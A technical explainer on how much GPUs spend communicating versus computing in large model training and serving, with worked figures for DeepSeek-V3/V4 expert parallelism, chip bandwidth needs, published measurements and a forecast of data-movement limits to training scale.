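Engineers can also give each chip several separate groups of layers. Using four groups reduces idle time as much as using four times as many microbatches, but each token's activations then cross between chips four times as often, which reduces Llama 3's 1.5 million operations per byte to about 390,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this trade usually quite favourable because so much margin remains. A newer schedule eliminates idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches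 and about twice as much memory.

### Expert parallelism in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 but is still a useful example because DeepSeek documented it in detail. The blog series *DeepSeek-V3* calls it an unusually clean example of an MoE model and notes that MLPerf, an industry benchmark, adopted it as a large-scale training test.

An expert in this model consists of three matrices of h by f weights. Two expand the token and one shrinks it again, so passing one token through one expert takes 6hf operations. The token takes up h bytes on the way out, at 8 bits, and the result takes up 2h bytes on the way back, at 16 bits. The forward pass therefore performs

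6hf ÷ 3h = 2f

operations per byte. The model's width has cancelled out. So has the number of experts per token, since each additional expert adds as much traffic as arithmetic in proportion. Adding tokens doesn't change the ratio either. Only the inner width of an expert matters, and in DeepSeek-V3 it is 2,048, which gives about 4,100 FLOP per byte.

| Link | FLOP per byte needed, 8-bit | Highest share of peak speed for V3's experts |
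|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 4,400 | 93% |
| GB200, NVLink | 5,600 | 74% |
| H800, NVLink | 9,900 | 41% |
| Rubin, NVLink | 11,700 | 35% |
| H100 or H800, InfiniBand | 39,600 | 10% |
| Rubin, scale-out | 87,500 | 5% |

The experts are communication-bound on every link in the table, but they do only part of the model's work. Each GPU also computes attention and a shared expert that processes every token, and neither requires sending tokens to other experts. Across the whole model, DeepSeek-V3 performs about 74 billion operations per token in the forward pass and sends about 10 MB in its 58 MoE layers, a ratio of 7,400 operations per byte. This higher figure applies when a GPU computes attention for some tokens while it sends others. NVLink is then fast enough on the H100 and GB200, but still not on the H800 or Rubin.

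Training needs less communication per operation than the forward pass alone. Li and colleagues observed that each MoE layer has four all-to-all exchanges, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, because the gradients must go to the same experts as the tokens. The backward pass thus repeats the traffic but does twice the arithmetic. If both passes use the same number formats, the ratio of computation to communication over the whole step is 1.5 times that of the forward pass, or about 11,100 for DeepSeek-V3. That is slightly more than an H800 needs over NVLink.

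DeepSeek's harder problem was InfiniBand, since each group of 64 GPUs spanned eight servers. Lockwood's page on *expert parallelism* calculates the traffic for a GPU that processes about 4,080 tokens, each of which goes to eight experts. With 16-bit numbers in both directions, the GPU sends 468 MB to the experts in every MoE layer and receives the same amount back, which adds up to 54 GB per forward pass across all MoE layers. At 50 GB/s, the transfers would take 1.1 seconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.15 seconds at peak 8-bit speed.

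DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending tokens as 8-bit numbers, which removed a quarter of the bytes, and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token then crosses InfiniBand at most four times, and each server can add up its experts' results before returning them. Together, these choices reduce the traffic from 54 GB to about 20 GB and the transfer time to 0.4 seconds.

This is still well above 0.15 seconds. But over a full training step, the workload performs about 22,000 operations per byte sent over InfiniBand, or 56% of the 39,600 that the GPU needs at peak speed. A GPU computing at 56% of its peak would spend equal time on computation and communication, and GPUs in large training runs often run below that speed.

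Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's forecast model has much less expert traffic than this. Each token goes to one expert per layer and then directly to an expert in the next layer, so it moves between chips at most once per layer in the forward pass, compared with eight trips out and eight back in DeepSeek-V3. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that using several experts requires more communication, but they treat that case as an extension of tensor parallelism and don't model it separately.

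### How much bandwidth is enough

DeepSeek used the same formula to advise chipmakers. V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so a chip can hide their communication if its compute-to-bandwidth ratio is at most 6,144 FLOP per byte. *DeepSeek-V4* restates this as 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of compute. DeepSeek argues that once a chip has that much bandwidth, devoting more of its area to links brings diminishing returns, and that designers should aim for this balance instead of increasing bandwidth unconditionally.

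The next table applies the rule to the 8-bit speeds and scale-up links of current chips.

| Chip | Link bandwidth needed for V4-Pro, GB/s | Link bandwidth available, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 320 | 450 |
| H800 | 320 | 200 |
| GB200 | 810 | 900 |
| Rubin | 2,850 | 1,500 |
| AMD MI455X | 3,260 | 1,800 |
| Google Ironwood | 750 | 600 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 410 | 1,280 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 160 | 1,000 |

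By DeepSeek's rule, Blackwell has enough bandwidth, but Rubin has only about half the bandwidth it needs at 8-bit precision. Amazon and Huawei have built chips with several times the bandwidth the rule requires. The advice not to add bandwidth unconditionally therefore suits Amazon and Huawei much better than NVIDIA or AMD.

The rule is strict in assuming that communication can overlap only with the experts' arithmetic. Over the whole model, V4-Pro performs about 12,500 operations per byte communicated in the forward pass. If a chip could overlap all of that work with communication, Rubin would need about 1,400 GB/s and would have just enough bandwidth. But the rule is also lenient, because it assumes perfect overlap and an even spread of tokens over the experts. In practice, popular experts receive more tokens, so their chips finish later.

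DeepSeek has measurements to support its claim that links can keep up. In its profile of a single MoE layer, total communication time was shorter than computation time. DeepSeek tested its software for overlapping communication and computation on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but the report doesn't specify the chip used for the profile, so the result can't show how Rubin would perform.

The threshold also depends on number formats that may soon change. V4 stores its experts' weights at 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit activations. Existing chips run this combination no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make it a third more efficient. If that made it a third faster, the same model would need a third more bandwidth to keep up.

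On the scale-out network, however, Rubin's 200 GB/s is enough for only about 1,200 TFLOP/s of V4-Pro's expert arithmetic, or 7% of Rubin's 8-bit speed. DeepSeek nevertheless removed V3's limit on the number of servers a token can reach. If all six of a token's experts are in different servers, V4-Pro performs about 6,100 expert operations per byte sent between servers, compared with at least 8,200 for V3. DeepSeek says it redesigned the parallelism to keep training efficient.

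### How model shapes have changed since 2020

The table lists three dense models and four MoE models. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, in 2021. Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's successor to K2. Its row describes the layer as given in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster.

| Model | Year | Width | Layers | Inner width | Experts per token | Total ÷ active weights | Largest batch, million tokens |
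|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 12,288 | 96 | 49,152 | dense | 1 | 3.2 |
| MT-NLG | 2021 | 20,480 | 105 | 81,920 | dense | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | dense | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 7,168 | 61 | 2,048 | 8 of 256 | 18 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 4,096 | 43 | 2,048 | 6 of 256 | 22 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 61 | 3,072 | 6 of 384 | 33 | 94.4 |
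| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | – | 3,072 | 16 of 896 | – | – |

Until 2021, developers made models larger partly by making them wider. Pati, Aga and colleagues (2023), in *Computation vs. Communication Scaling for Future Transformers on Future Hardware*, showed that greater width helps tensor parallelism, because operations per byte grow with the sum of model width and text length, divided by the number of chips in the group. They also warned that models were growing faster than GPU memory, which pushes engineers to use larger groups and so undoes the benefit.

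The MoE models in the table are much narrower, and their developers have grown them mainly by adding experts. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial guide, notes that V4-Pro has the same width and number of layers as V3, and all of its growth from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion weights comes from more and larger experts. Only the larger experts raise the FLOP per byte of expert parallelism.

The dense models used 16-bit messages and DeepSeek mixes 8 and 16 bits, so FLOP per number sent is the fairer measure. The next table gives this ratio for the heaviest forward-pass traffic in each model, assuming 8-way tensor parallelism for the dense models and DeepSeek's message formats for the rest.

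| Model | Heaviest traffic | FLOP per number sent, experts only | FLOP per number sent, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Tensor parallelism | – | 9,200 |
| MT-NLG | Tensor parallelism | – | 15,400 |
| Llama 3 405B | Tensor parallelism | – | 12,300 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Expert parallelism | 6,100 | 11,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Expert parallelism | 6,100 | 12,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Expert parallelism | 9,200 | 18,700 |
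| Kimi K3 | Expert parallelism | 9,200 | – |

Models do not need more communication per operation than they used to. DeepSeek-V3 performs slightly fewer operations per number communicated than Llama 3, but V4-Pro performs about twice as many as GPT-3. The comparison is rough because splitting a dense model four ways instead of eight would double its ratio.

Kimi K3 shows another way to do more arithmetic with the same traffic. Before a token goes to its 16 experts, a shared matrix compresses it from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and another matrix restores the width afterwards. If GPUs exchange the compressed version, K3 sends as many numbers per layer as DeepSeek-V3 does with eight experts, but its routed experts perform 1.5 times as much arithmetic. The two extra matrices and K3's two shared experts add arithmetic that requires no traffic between GPUs. With DeepSeek's message formats, the whole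 feed-forward part performs about 8,300 operations per byte, compared with 4,600 in V3 and 7,200 in V4-Pro.

The number of operations a GPU needs per number communicated has risen faster than the number models perform. In the forward pass, GPT-3 performed more than five times as many as a V100 needed over NVLink, and Llama 3 performed nearly three times as many as an H100 needed. V4-Pro performs only 7% more than Rubin needs with 8-bit arithmetic and DeepSeek's message formats. In training, all three margins are 1.5 times as large. V4-Pro's real margin on Rubin would be somewhat larger still, because parts of the model run at 16 bits and keep the GPU busy for longer.

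For data parallelism, sparser models have cancelled out the benefit of larger batches. DeepSeek's batches are up to 30 times as large as GPT-3's, but the ratio of total to active weights has risen from 1 to 33. Dividing each batch by this ratio gives 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, 3.5 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9 million for V4-Pro. With 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, GPT-3's batch could keep about 240 copies of the model busy and V4-Pro's about 220. With 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin, V4-Pro's batch could keep only about 50 copies busy. Llama 3, a dense model with a large batch, could have used 1,200 copies on H100s.

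The newer models are also shallower, so each token passes through fewer exchanges in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to an earlier set of dense models in which the number of layers is 3.67 × N^0.27, where N is the number of weights in millions. The rule gives 96 layers for GPT-3, which has 96, and 120 for Llama 3 405B, which has 126. It works for the MoE models only if N counts just the active weights, in which case it gives 63 layers for DeepSeek-V3 and 68 for V4-Pro, which both have 61. With total weights, it would give V4-Pro more than 170. MoE models have therefore grown much larger without becoming as deep as dense models of the same size probably would be.

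### Long texts, text generation and reinforcement learning

Attention takes more computation per token in longer texts, because each token is compared with more earlier ones. Tensor and expert parallelism still send the same amount of data per token, so the FLOP per byte sent rises. But when a text is too long for one GPU, engineers split it across several, which must then exchange the vectors that attention uses to represent earlier tokens.

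V4 compresses these vectors before the exchange. In about half of its layers, one entry of 512 numbers represents four tokens, and in most of the others it represents 128 tokens. This comes to 128 or 4 numbers per token, not counting a small index, compared with 2,048 in the common design that DeepSeek uses as a baseline. Compression also reduces arithmetic. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per generated token that its predecessor V3.2 did, which leaves less computation to overlap with expert traffic.

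Generating text one token at a time makes the messages in tensor and expert parallelism very small, though the formulas stay the same. *Wide‑EP Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) Serving* gives the average payload per GPU as tokens × experts per token × width × bytes per number. For V4-Pro with 32 tokens on each GPU, that is 1.4 MB sent to the experts and 2.8 MB sent back. Rubin's NVLink could transfer both in under 3 microseconds. If each exchange also takes 5 microseconds to start, the 122 exchanges in 61 layers add 0.6 milliseconds to every token, more than three times the transfer time. Startup alone would limit each user to about 1,600 tokens per second.

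Reinforcement learning adds another kind of transfer. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Companies often generate the answers on separate GPUs, which need the new weights after each update. At 8 bits, V4-Pro's weights take up about 1.6 TB. The network cards of one Rubin rack could send them in about 0.1 seconds at full speed, while a single 800 Gb/s connection to another data centre would take 16 seconds. The 0.1-second delay hardly matters, and the 16-second delay is tolerable if each update follows several minutes of generating answers.

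## How much time real systems spend communicating

Published figures for communication range from a few per cent of a training step to more than half. Jobs do differ that much, but researchers also measure different things. Total communication time includes transfers that run while the chip is computing. Exposed communication is the time when the chip has nothing to compute during a transfer, and only this time makes a step longer. Many reports give only model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s used for the arithmetic the model requires. MFU falls when chips wait for data to arrive, but also for many other reasons.

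### Alibaba's cluster in 2018 and 2019

Communication dominated some training clusters before large language models existed. *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2019) analysed tens of thousands of jobs run at Alibaba between December 2018 and January 2019. Exchanging weights and gradients took about 22% of the average job's time. Weighted by the number of GPUs in each job, the share was 62%, because the largest jobs spent the largest share of their time communicating.

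Most of the large jobs used parameter servers, which are machines that store the model's weights. Each GPU fetched weights from them at the start of a step and returned gradients at the end, over PCIe and 25 Gb/s Ethernet. More than 40% of these jobs spent over 80% of their time communicating.

Wang and colleagues estimated these shares by counting the operations and bytes in each job, assuming that the hardware ran at 70% of its rated speeds, and adding up the resulting times as if nothing overlapped. They then timed six models on a test cluster. Most estimates were within 10% of the measured time, but the one for a speech model was off by about two thirds. The test cluster's links reached only 27 to 69% of their rated speed, so the 70% assumption probably made communication look faster than it was.

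The cluster's hardware had a low compute-to-bandwidth ratio by later standards. A GPU with 11 TFLOP/s and 25 Gb/s of Ethernet has to perform about 3,500 operations per byte sent to spend as much time computing as communicating, less than a fifth of what an H100 needs over InfiniBand. The jobs were slow because they did very little arithmetic for each byte they sent. One of Alibaba's product recommendation models performed 331 billion operations per step and sent 3 GB, or about 110 operations per byte. Training Llama 3 took about 190,000 operations per byte of gradients exchanged.

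Better software and faster links greatly reduced communication time. With parameter servers and Ethernet, the recommendation model would have spent an estimated 95% of its time communicating. Alibaba's engineers instead divided its largest weight tables among the GPUs and used NVLink, and the measured share was 25%.

### A projection from 2023

Pati and colleagues tried to predict how the share of time spent communicating would change as models and chips grew. They had only four AMD MI210 GPUs, too few to train a large model, so they timed its parts separately. They recorded the operations in a training step of BERT on one GPU, measured how the time for each depended on the model's width and the length of the text, and timed all-reduces of various sizes over all four GPUs. They used these measurements to project step times for nearly 200 combinations of width, text length and tensor-parallel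 group size. The projections were typically off by about 15% for matrix multiplications and 11% for all-reduces.

To represent future chips, they made arithmetic two or four times faster relative to the links, the range they had found in NVIDIA's and AMD's chips between 2018 and 2020.

| Chip | Tensor-parallel communication, share of step | Gradient exchange, relative to the computation that can hide it |
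|---|---|---|
| MI210 | 20–50% | 20–55% |
| Arithmetic 2× faster relative to links | 30–65% | 50–100% |
| Arithmetic 4× faster relative to links | 40–75% | 80–210% |

Tensor-parallel communication adds its full duration to the training step because the next operation has to wait for it. Gradients can travel while the GPU computes, so they lengthen the step only when their exchange takes longer than the available computation. In one example, a model with a width of 65,536, running on groups of 128 GPUs with the fastest arithmetic, spent 47% of its time on tensor-parallel communication, while its gradient exchange overlapped entirely with computation. Pati and colleagues assumed that all traffic used the fast links inside a server, and warned that with slower links between servers, some of the gradient exchange would lengthen the step too.

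The hardware has since changed roughly as they assumed. NVIDIA's ratio of 16-bit compute to NVLink bandwidth rose 2.6-fold from the A100 to Rubin, although this took six years, and the move to 8-bit arithmetic raised FLOP per byte much further.

However, engineers did not split models across GPUs as the projection assumed. Pati and colleagues estimated group sizes from the growth of models and GPU memory. They expected a model with a width of about 16,000 to need groups of 64 GPUs, and later models to need several hundred. Llama 3 has that width, but Meta used groups of eight and divided the layers over 16 pipeline stages. Pati and colleagues left pipeline parallelism out of their projection, although they mentioned it as a way to keep groups small.

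The formula for tensor parallelism in the previous section gives about 6,100 operations per byte for Llama 3 split over eight H100s, so its tensor-parallel communication would take 26% of the time at peak speeds without overlap. Splitting it over 64 H100s would reduce that to about 770 operations per byte, and communication would take 74% of the time even if NVLink connected them all. The projection was reasonable for the jobs it described, but Meta avoided running one. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism altogether when it trained V3.

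### More GPUs and newer GPUs

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured training steps on up to 2,048 H100s. In their main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, and each GPU processed two 4,096-token texts per step. They used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), the memory-saving variant in which GPUs gather weights from one another as needed.

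Communication mostly overlapped with computation up to 128 GPUs. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs did only about 10 times as much work. Power per GPU fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

The rated bandwidth of the links cannot explain this drop. The arithmetic for one training step takes at least 0.35 seconds on an H100. Gathering the weights and combining the gradients in 16-bit numbers would take about 0.07 seconds at the full speed of a server's InfiniBand cards, with either 128 or 2,048 GPUs. But the software passed the data around a ring of GPUs, and a longer ring needs more transfers, each with its own delay. Fernandez and colleagues found that these collective operations became limited by latency as the cluster grew.

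Sharing each copy of the model among a small group of GPUs through tensor parallelism recovered most of the loss, because fewer GPUs had to take part in each ring. Throughput on 2,048 GPUs rose by 53%, which brought per-GPU speed back to about 96% of its level on 128 GPUs. The 37% drop comes from plain FSDP with a small model, so it is a poor estimate of what a well-tuned run loses on a cluster of this size.

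Adding GPUs is less effective when the batch can't grow. With 32 texts per step, MFU fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32 servers. Beyond four servers there were more GPUs than texts, so several GPUs had to share each text, and each had too little arithmetic to keep it busy while they exchanged data. Tuning helped less here, since these figures already use the best way the researchers found to split the work at each number of servers.

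Fernandez and colleagues also compared hardware generations, again with the best split for each. MFU was 59.7% on A100s and 40.8% on H100s. Each H100 trained about 2.2 times as fast as an A100, although its peak 16-bit speed is 3.2 times as high. They attribute the lower utilization to a 13% increase in exposed communication. Their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the links from that of memory, because NVLink bandwidth (up 1.5-fold) and memory bandwidth (up 1.7-fold) both rose less than peak speed between the two chips.

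Utilization rose from the V100 to the A100, an exception to the downward trend, even though the ratio of compute to NVLink bandwidth increased from about 830 to 1,040 FLOP per byte. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the V100's lack of optimised attention software and of hardware features introduced with the A100.

### Large runs from 2024 to 2026

Production measurements often show that communication takes a large share of step time. Li and colleagues obtained traces of five models that a partner company trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs but did not allow to be named. The highest share for each model was 20, 27, 53, 43 and 55%. These percentages don't show how much of the communication overlapped with computation.

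DeepSeek reported that expert traffic between servers took about as long as the computation for DeepSeek-V3. Its engineers scheduled most of this traffic to run during computation. A trace of such a run could therefore show links busy for much of the step while the GPUs rarely waited for them.

MFU figures are easier to find, but they depend on the peak speed used to calculate them. The next table compares two training runs and a throughput test.

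| Model | GPUs | Main arithmetic | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 8-bit | 35% | 17% |
| Olmo-core test, 1.2 trillion weights (2026) | 512 B300s | 8-bit | 38% | 19% |

Meta reported the Llama 3 figure itself. It also measured 43% on 8,192 GPUs, so doubling the cluster lowered the figure by only two percentage points. Meta attributed the drop to keeping the batch size the same, which left each copy of the model with half as much text to process per step.

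The DeepSeek figures follow from the company's report that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours. With 37 billion active weights and six operations per weight per token, that is about 340 TFLOP/s per GPU, or a third of the H800's 16-bit peak and a sixth (17%) of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's GPUs did nearly as much useful arithmetic per second as Meta's, so comparing 17% with Llama 3's 41% could misleadingly suggest that DeepSeek's were mostly waiting.

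The third row comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes Ai2's new training software, which reached 858 TFLOP/s per GPU on eight-GPU B300 servers. Tao and colleagues divide throughput by the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, so that all their results share one denominator.

Tao and colleagues also timed communication directly on Blackwell, training a small MoE model at 16 bits on four B300s with every expert reachable over NVLink. Moving tokens to and from the experts took 14.8% of GPU time. Overlapping all of this communication with computation, without slowing the computation, would have made training at most 17% faster, or about 15% after excluding the transfers that already overlapped.

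In one test, overlapping communication with computation gained 1%. Each batch was split in two so that one half could communicate while the other computed. This overlapped most of the communication, but the transfers took twice as long and the matrix multiplications a fifth longer. Communication and computation competed for the same GPU cores and memory, and the smaller batches were less efficient. In this test, the share of time spent on non-overlapped communication before the change was a poor estimate of what overlap could save.

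The links also ran far below their rated speed. In each MoE layer, a GPU sent about 400 MB in each of four exchanges, assuming the experts were spread evenly over the four GPUs. At 900 GB/s, this would take 1.8 milliseconds per layer. The measured share of time spent communicating works out to about 6 milliseconds per layer. Startup delays, waiting for other GPUs and inefficient transfers could all contribute to the difference. A calculation from peak bandwidth alone would have put communication at about 4% of the step instead of the measured 15%.

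### Why low MFU does not prove a communication limit

A GPU can have low MFU without waiting for another GPU. When training large models, GPUs often don't have enough memory for all the activations that the backward pass needs, so the software discards some and computes them again. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, but MFU counts only the first computation. In Ai2's controlled test, recomputing every layer reduced throughput by about a fifth. The 1.2-trillion-weight model used this method, so its 38% MFU would probably have been closer to 48% with enough memory to avoid recomputation.

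MoE models lose utilization in other ways too. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so the GPU reads more weights from memory per operation than in a dense model. If the software has to get each expert's token count from the CPU before it can start the next operation, the GPU waits. Uneven expert loads, idle pipeline stages and restarts after hardware faults also lower average utilization over a run. Faster links would do little to reduce most of these losses.

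Software alone can change MFU by a factor of three. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 16 A100s with two widely used frameworks, Megatron-LM and TorchTitan, and let an AI agent tune each over 15 trials. The best step took 0.44 seconds with Megatron-LM and 1.50 seconds with TorchTitan. Because the model, chips and links were the same, MFU was 3.4 times as high with Megatron-LM. Fifteen trials may not have found the best settings for either framework, but a buyer who saw only the TorchTitan result could easily have blamed the network for the slow steps.

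A GPU may also have to wait for data from the CPU. Some serving systems store the context of earlier conversations in the CPU's memory and copy it back to the GPU over PCIe when a user returns. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* (2026) found that on H100 and B200 systems, PCIe transfers caused up to 99% of the delay before an answer, and the GPUs used only 28% of their rated power on average. Doubling NVLink bandwidth would not have helped, because this data does not travel over NVLink.

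A better test is to change the bandwidth and see how much the step time changes. Ding and colleagues recorded real training steps on a supercomputer with four A100s per server, kept the measured computation times, and simulated the communication on a network with twice the bandwidth. Faster links between servers shortened the step by up to 28.7%. If doubling the bandwidth halves transfer time, a job with that gain must have spent at least 57% of its step on those transfers.

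Two larger training jobs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, gained only 3.9% and 3.4%. By the same reasoning, exposed transfers took less than 8% of their steps, and Ding and colleagues concluded that computation limited these jobs. The number of GPUs in a job therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it waits for the network. Two of the smaller jobs gained 54% and 47% from doubling the number of GPUs in the scale-up domain, far more than from faster links. The simulation does not adapt jobs to the new network, so it may understate the value of an upgrade.

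The share of communication that a job hides behind computation can also be misleading. Ding and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek-style MoE model on eight A100s and compared spreading its experts over all eight GPUs with spreading them over groups of four. The smaller groups hid a larger share of communication, but each step took longer. With groups of four, there were two copies of each expert, and the GPUs had to exchange many more weights and gradients to keep the copies the same. This traffic added more time than the better overlap saved.

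### Serving DeepSeek R1 on racks and servers

The clearest evidence that network design affects serving comes from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, reported in *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. In May 2026, the benchmark tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, on GB200 NVL72 racks and eight-GPU B200 servers. Both systems used the same software and 4-bit weights, prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, and separate GPUs for reading prompts and generating answers.

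Sharing the same GPUs among more users raises total throughput but lowers the speed each user gets, so the table compares throughput at the same speed per user.

| Tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | B200, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
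| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 433 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

The rack's advantage peaks at 4.4 times and almost disappears at both ends of the range. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs 13% more per hour than a B200, so the rack's advantage in cost per token is at most 3.9 times.

The two systems have nearly the same GPUs, with the same NVLink bandwidth and about 10% more arithmetic speed in the rack, so most of the difference in the middle of the table must come from the size of the scale-up domain. The fastest settings, above about 200 tokens per second per user, support this. Both systems place the experts on groups of eight GPUs at those settings, so the rack gets no benefit from its larger domain and performs about as well as the servers, or slightly worse.

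SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the speed of Ethernet. Expert traffic gets 900 GB/s per GPU over NVLink but only 50 GB/s once it leaves a B200 server, so transfers can take up to 18 times as long, which is too long to overlap fully with computation. This explains why engineers avoid wide expert groups on B200 servers, but not what slowed the servers in the test. Every B200 configuration SemiAnalysis lists keeps its experts in groups of eight or four GPUs, so their traffic never had to cross Ethernet.

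The B200 probably loses time reading memory instead, because its groups are small. At 4 bits plus scale factors, R1's weights take up about 380 GB, or 47 GB per GPU in a group of eight and 12 GB in a group of 32. A Blackwell GPU reads about 8 TB/s from its memory, so reading its share takes 6 milliseconds in the small group and 1.5 in the large one. At 125 tokens per second, each user receives a token every 8 milliseconds. The GPU doesn't need every expert for every batch, and the software can sometimes produce several tokens in one pass, but a small group still has much less time left for other work. A larger domain helps because each GPU stores and reads fewer experts. The comparison is strong evidence that a 72-GPU domain is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much time either system spends communicating.

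The peak ratio of 4.4 is also uncertain, because SemiAnalysis lists no GB200 configuration between 91 and 164 tokens per second per user. The figure of 4,130 at 125 tokens per second per user is an estimate from a curve through the measured points. A straight line between the two neighbouring points would give a ratio of about 5, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale would give about 3.4.

Two measurements, both taken with 180 simultaneous requests, allow a more direct comparison. The B200 system used 44 GPUs and gave each user 126 tokens per second. The GB200 system used 36 GPUs, with its experts spread over 32 of them, and gave each user 164 tokens per second. The GB200 system's throughput per GPU was 28% higher, and each user's answer arrived 30% faster. An operator could use this extra speed to serve more users instead, which is how a moderate advantage at equal load becomes a roughly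 fourfold one at equal speed.

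## The forecast that data movement will limit training

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can become before its GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data. For H100s, they put this limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 400 times the largest run then known. They found a second limit near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP that adding GPUs cannot overcome, because delays alone would stretch the run beyond three months. In its summary of their paper, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expected developers to reach the first limit in around three years, or about 2027.

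The first limit has since risen. For NVIDIA's newer racks, the paper's formula gives a limit at least ten times as high, and developers now train with larger batches than the paper assumed. The summary's growth rates also imply a somewhat later date than the one it gives.

### Four premises

The forecast assumes that a training run lasts three months. Developers could train for longer, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because a model trained with ageing hardware and methods would be outdated at release.

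It also assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that a given amount of compute produces the best model when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Training a dense model takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights needs about 120N² operations, and a model ten times as large needs 100 times the compute.

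Another premise is that batch size, the number of tokens per training step, grows as compute to the power 1/6, from 4.2 million at GPT-3's scale to 27 million for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The last is that the number of layers grows roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.27, the rule that the previous sections compared with real models.

These two premises matter because GPUs can process the tokens of a batch at the same time, but must compute layers and training steps in sequence. Suppose a company increases its compute 100-fold. The model has ten times as many weights and needs ten times as many tokens, but the batch only slightly more than doubles, so training takes 4.6 times as many steps. Each step also passes through 1.9 times as many layers, so the company has to fit almost nine times as many sequential operations into the same three months.

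Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little direct evidence for the exponent of 1/6. They derived it from a 2018 argument by McCandlish and colleagues about gradient noise. A gradient computed from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights, and a larger batch reduces the noise. As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect, so it benefits from more tokens per step. If the useful batch size is inversely proportional to the model's remaining avoidable error, and that error falls as compute to the power −1/6, the batch can grow as compute to the power 1/6.

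The model is deliberately optimistic in other respects. It assumes that GPUs never fail and that the experts in a sparse model receive equal shares of the tokens. It also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another.

### The formula for the largest efficient run

A cluster stays efficient as long as every chip gets a large enough piece of each matrix multiplication. The formula counts how many such pieces a training step contains, and so how many chips can share it. It uses these symbols:

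| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Tokens per training step, over the whole cluster |
| L | Layers |
| E | Total weights divided by active weights (1 for a dense model) |
| C | Speed of one device, in FLOP/s |
| s | Length of the run, in seconds |
| d′ | Smallest efficient width of a device's block of weights |
| b′ | Smallest efficient number of tokens per multiplication |

The minimum d′, derived in the previous section on communication per operation, depends on the speed of the links. The other minimum, b′, depends on the speed of memory. A device has to read and rewrite its running total of gradients for every group of tokens, and if the group is too small, this takes longer than the arithmetic.

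1. The model is split as far as possible: one pipeline stage per layer, one group of devices per expert, and blocks of d′ by d′ weights within each expert.
2. An efficient pipeline needs about 2L microbatches per step. The number of copies of the model is therefore at most b ÷ (2LE × b′).
3. Multiplying the four kinds of parallelism gives the largest efficient number of devices, bN ÷ (4LE × d′² × b′).
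4. In s seconds, each of these devices performs C × s operations, and together they have to perform the 120N² ÷ E operations that the Chinchilla law requires.

Solving for N and then for total compute gives

largest efficient run = (1 ÷ 1,920E) × (b × C × s ÷ (L × d′² × b′))².

For a dense model on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each eight-GPU server as one device because the links between servers are the tightest constraint. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, d′ is 26,400 and b′ is 591. The resulting limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for a model with about 13 trillion weights trained on about 2.5 million GPUs.

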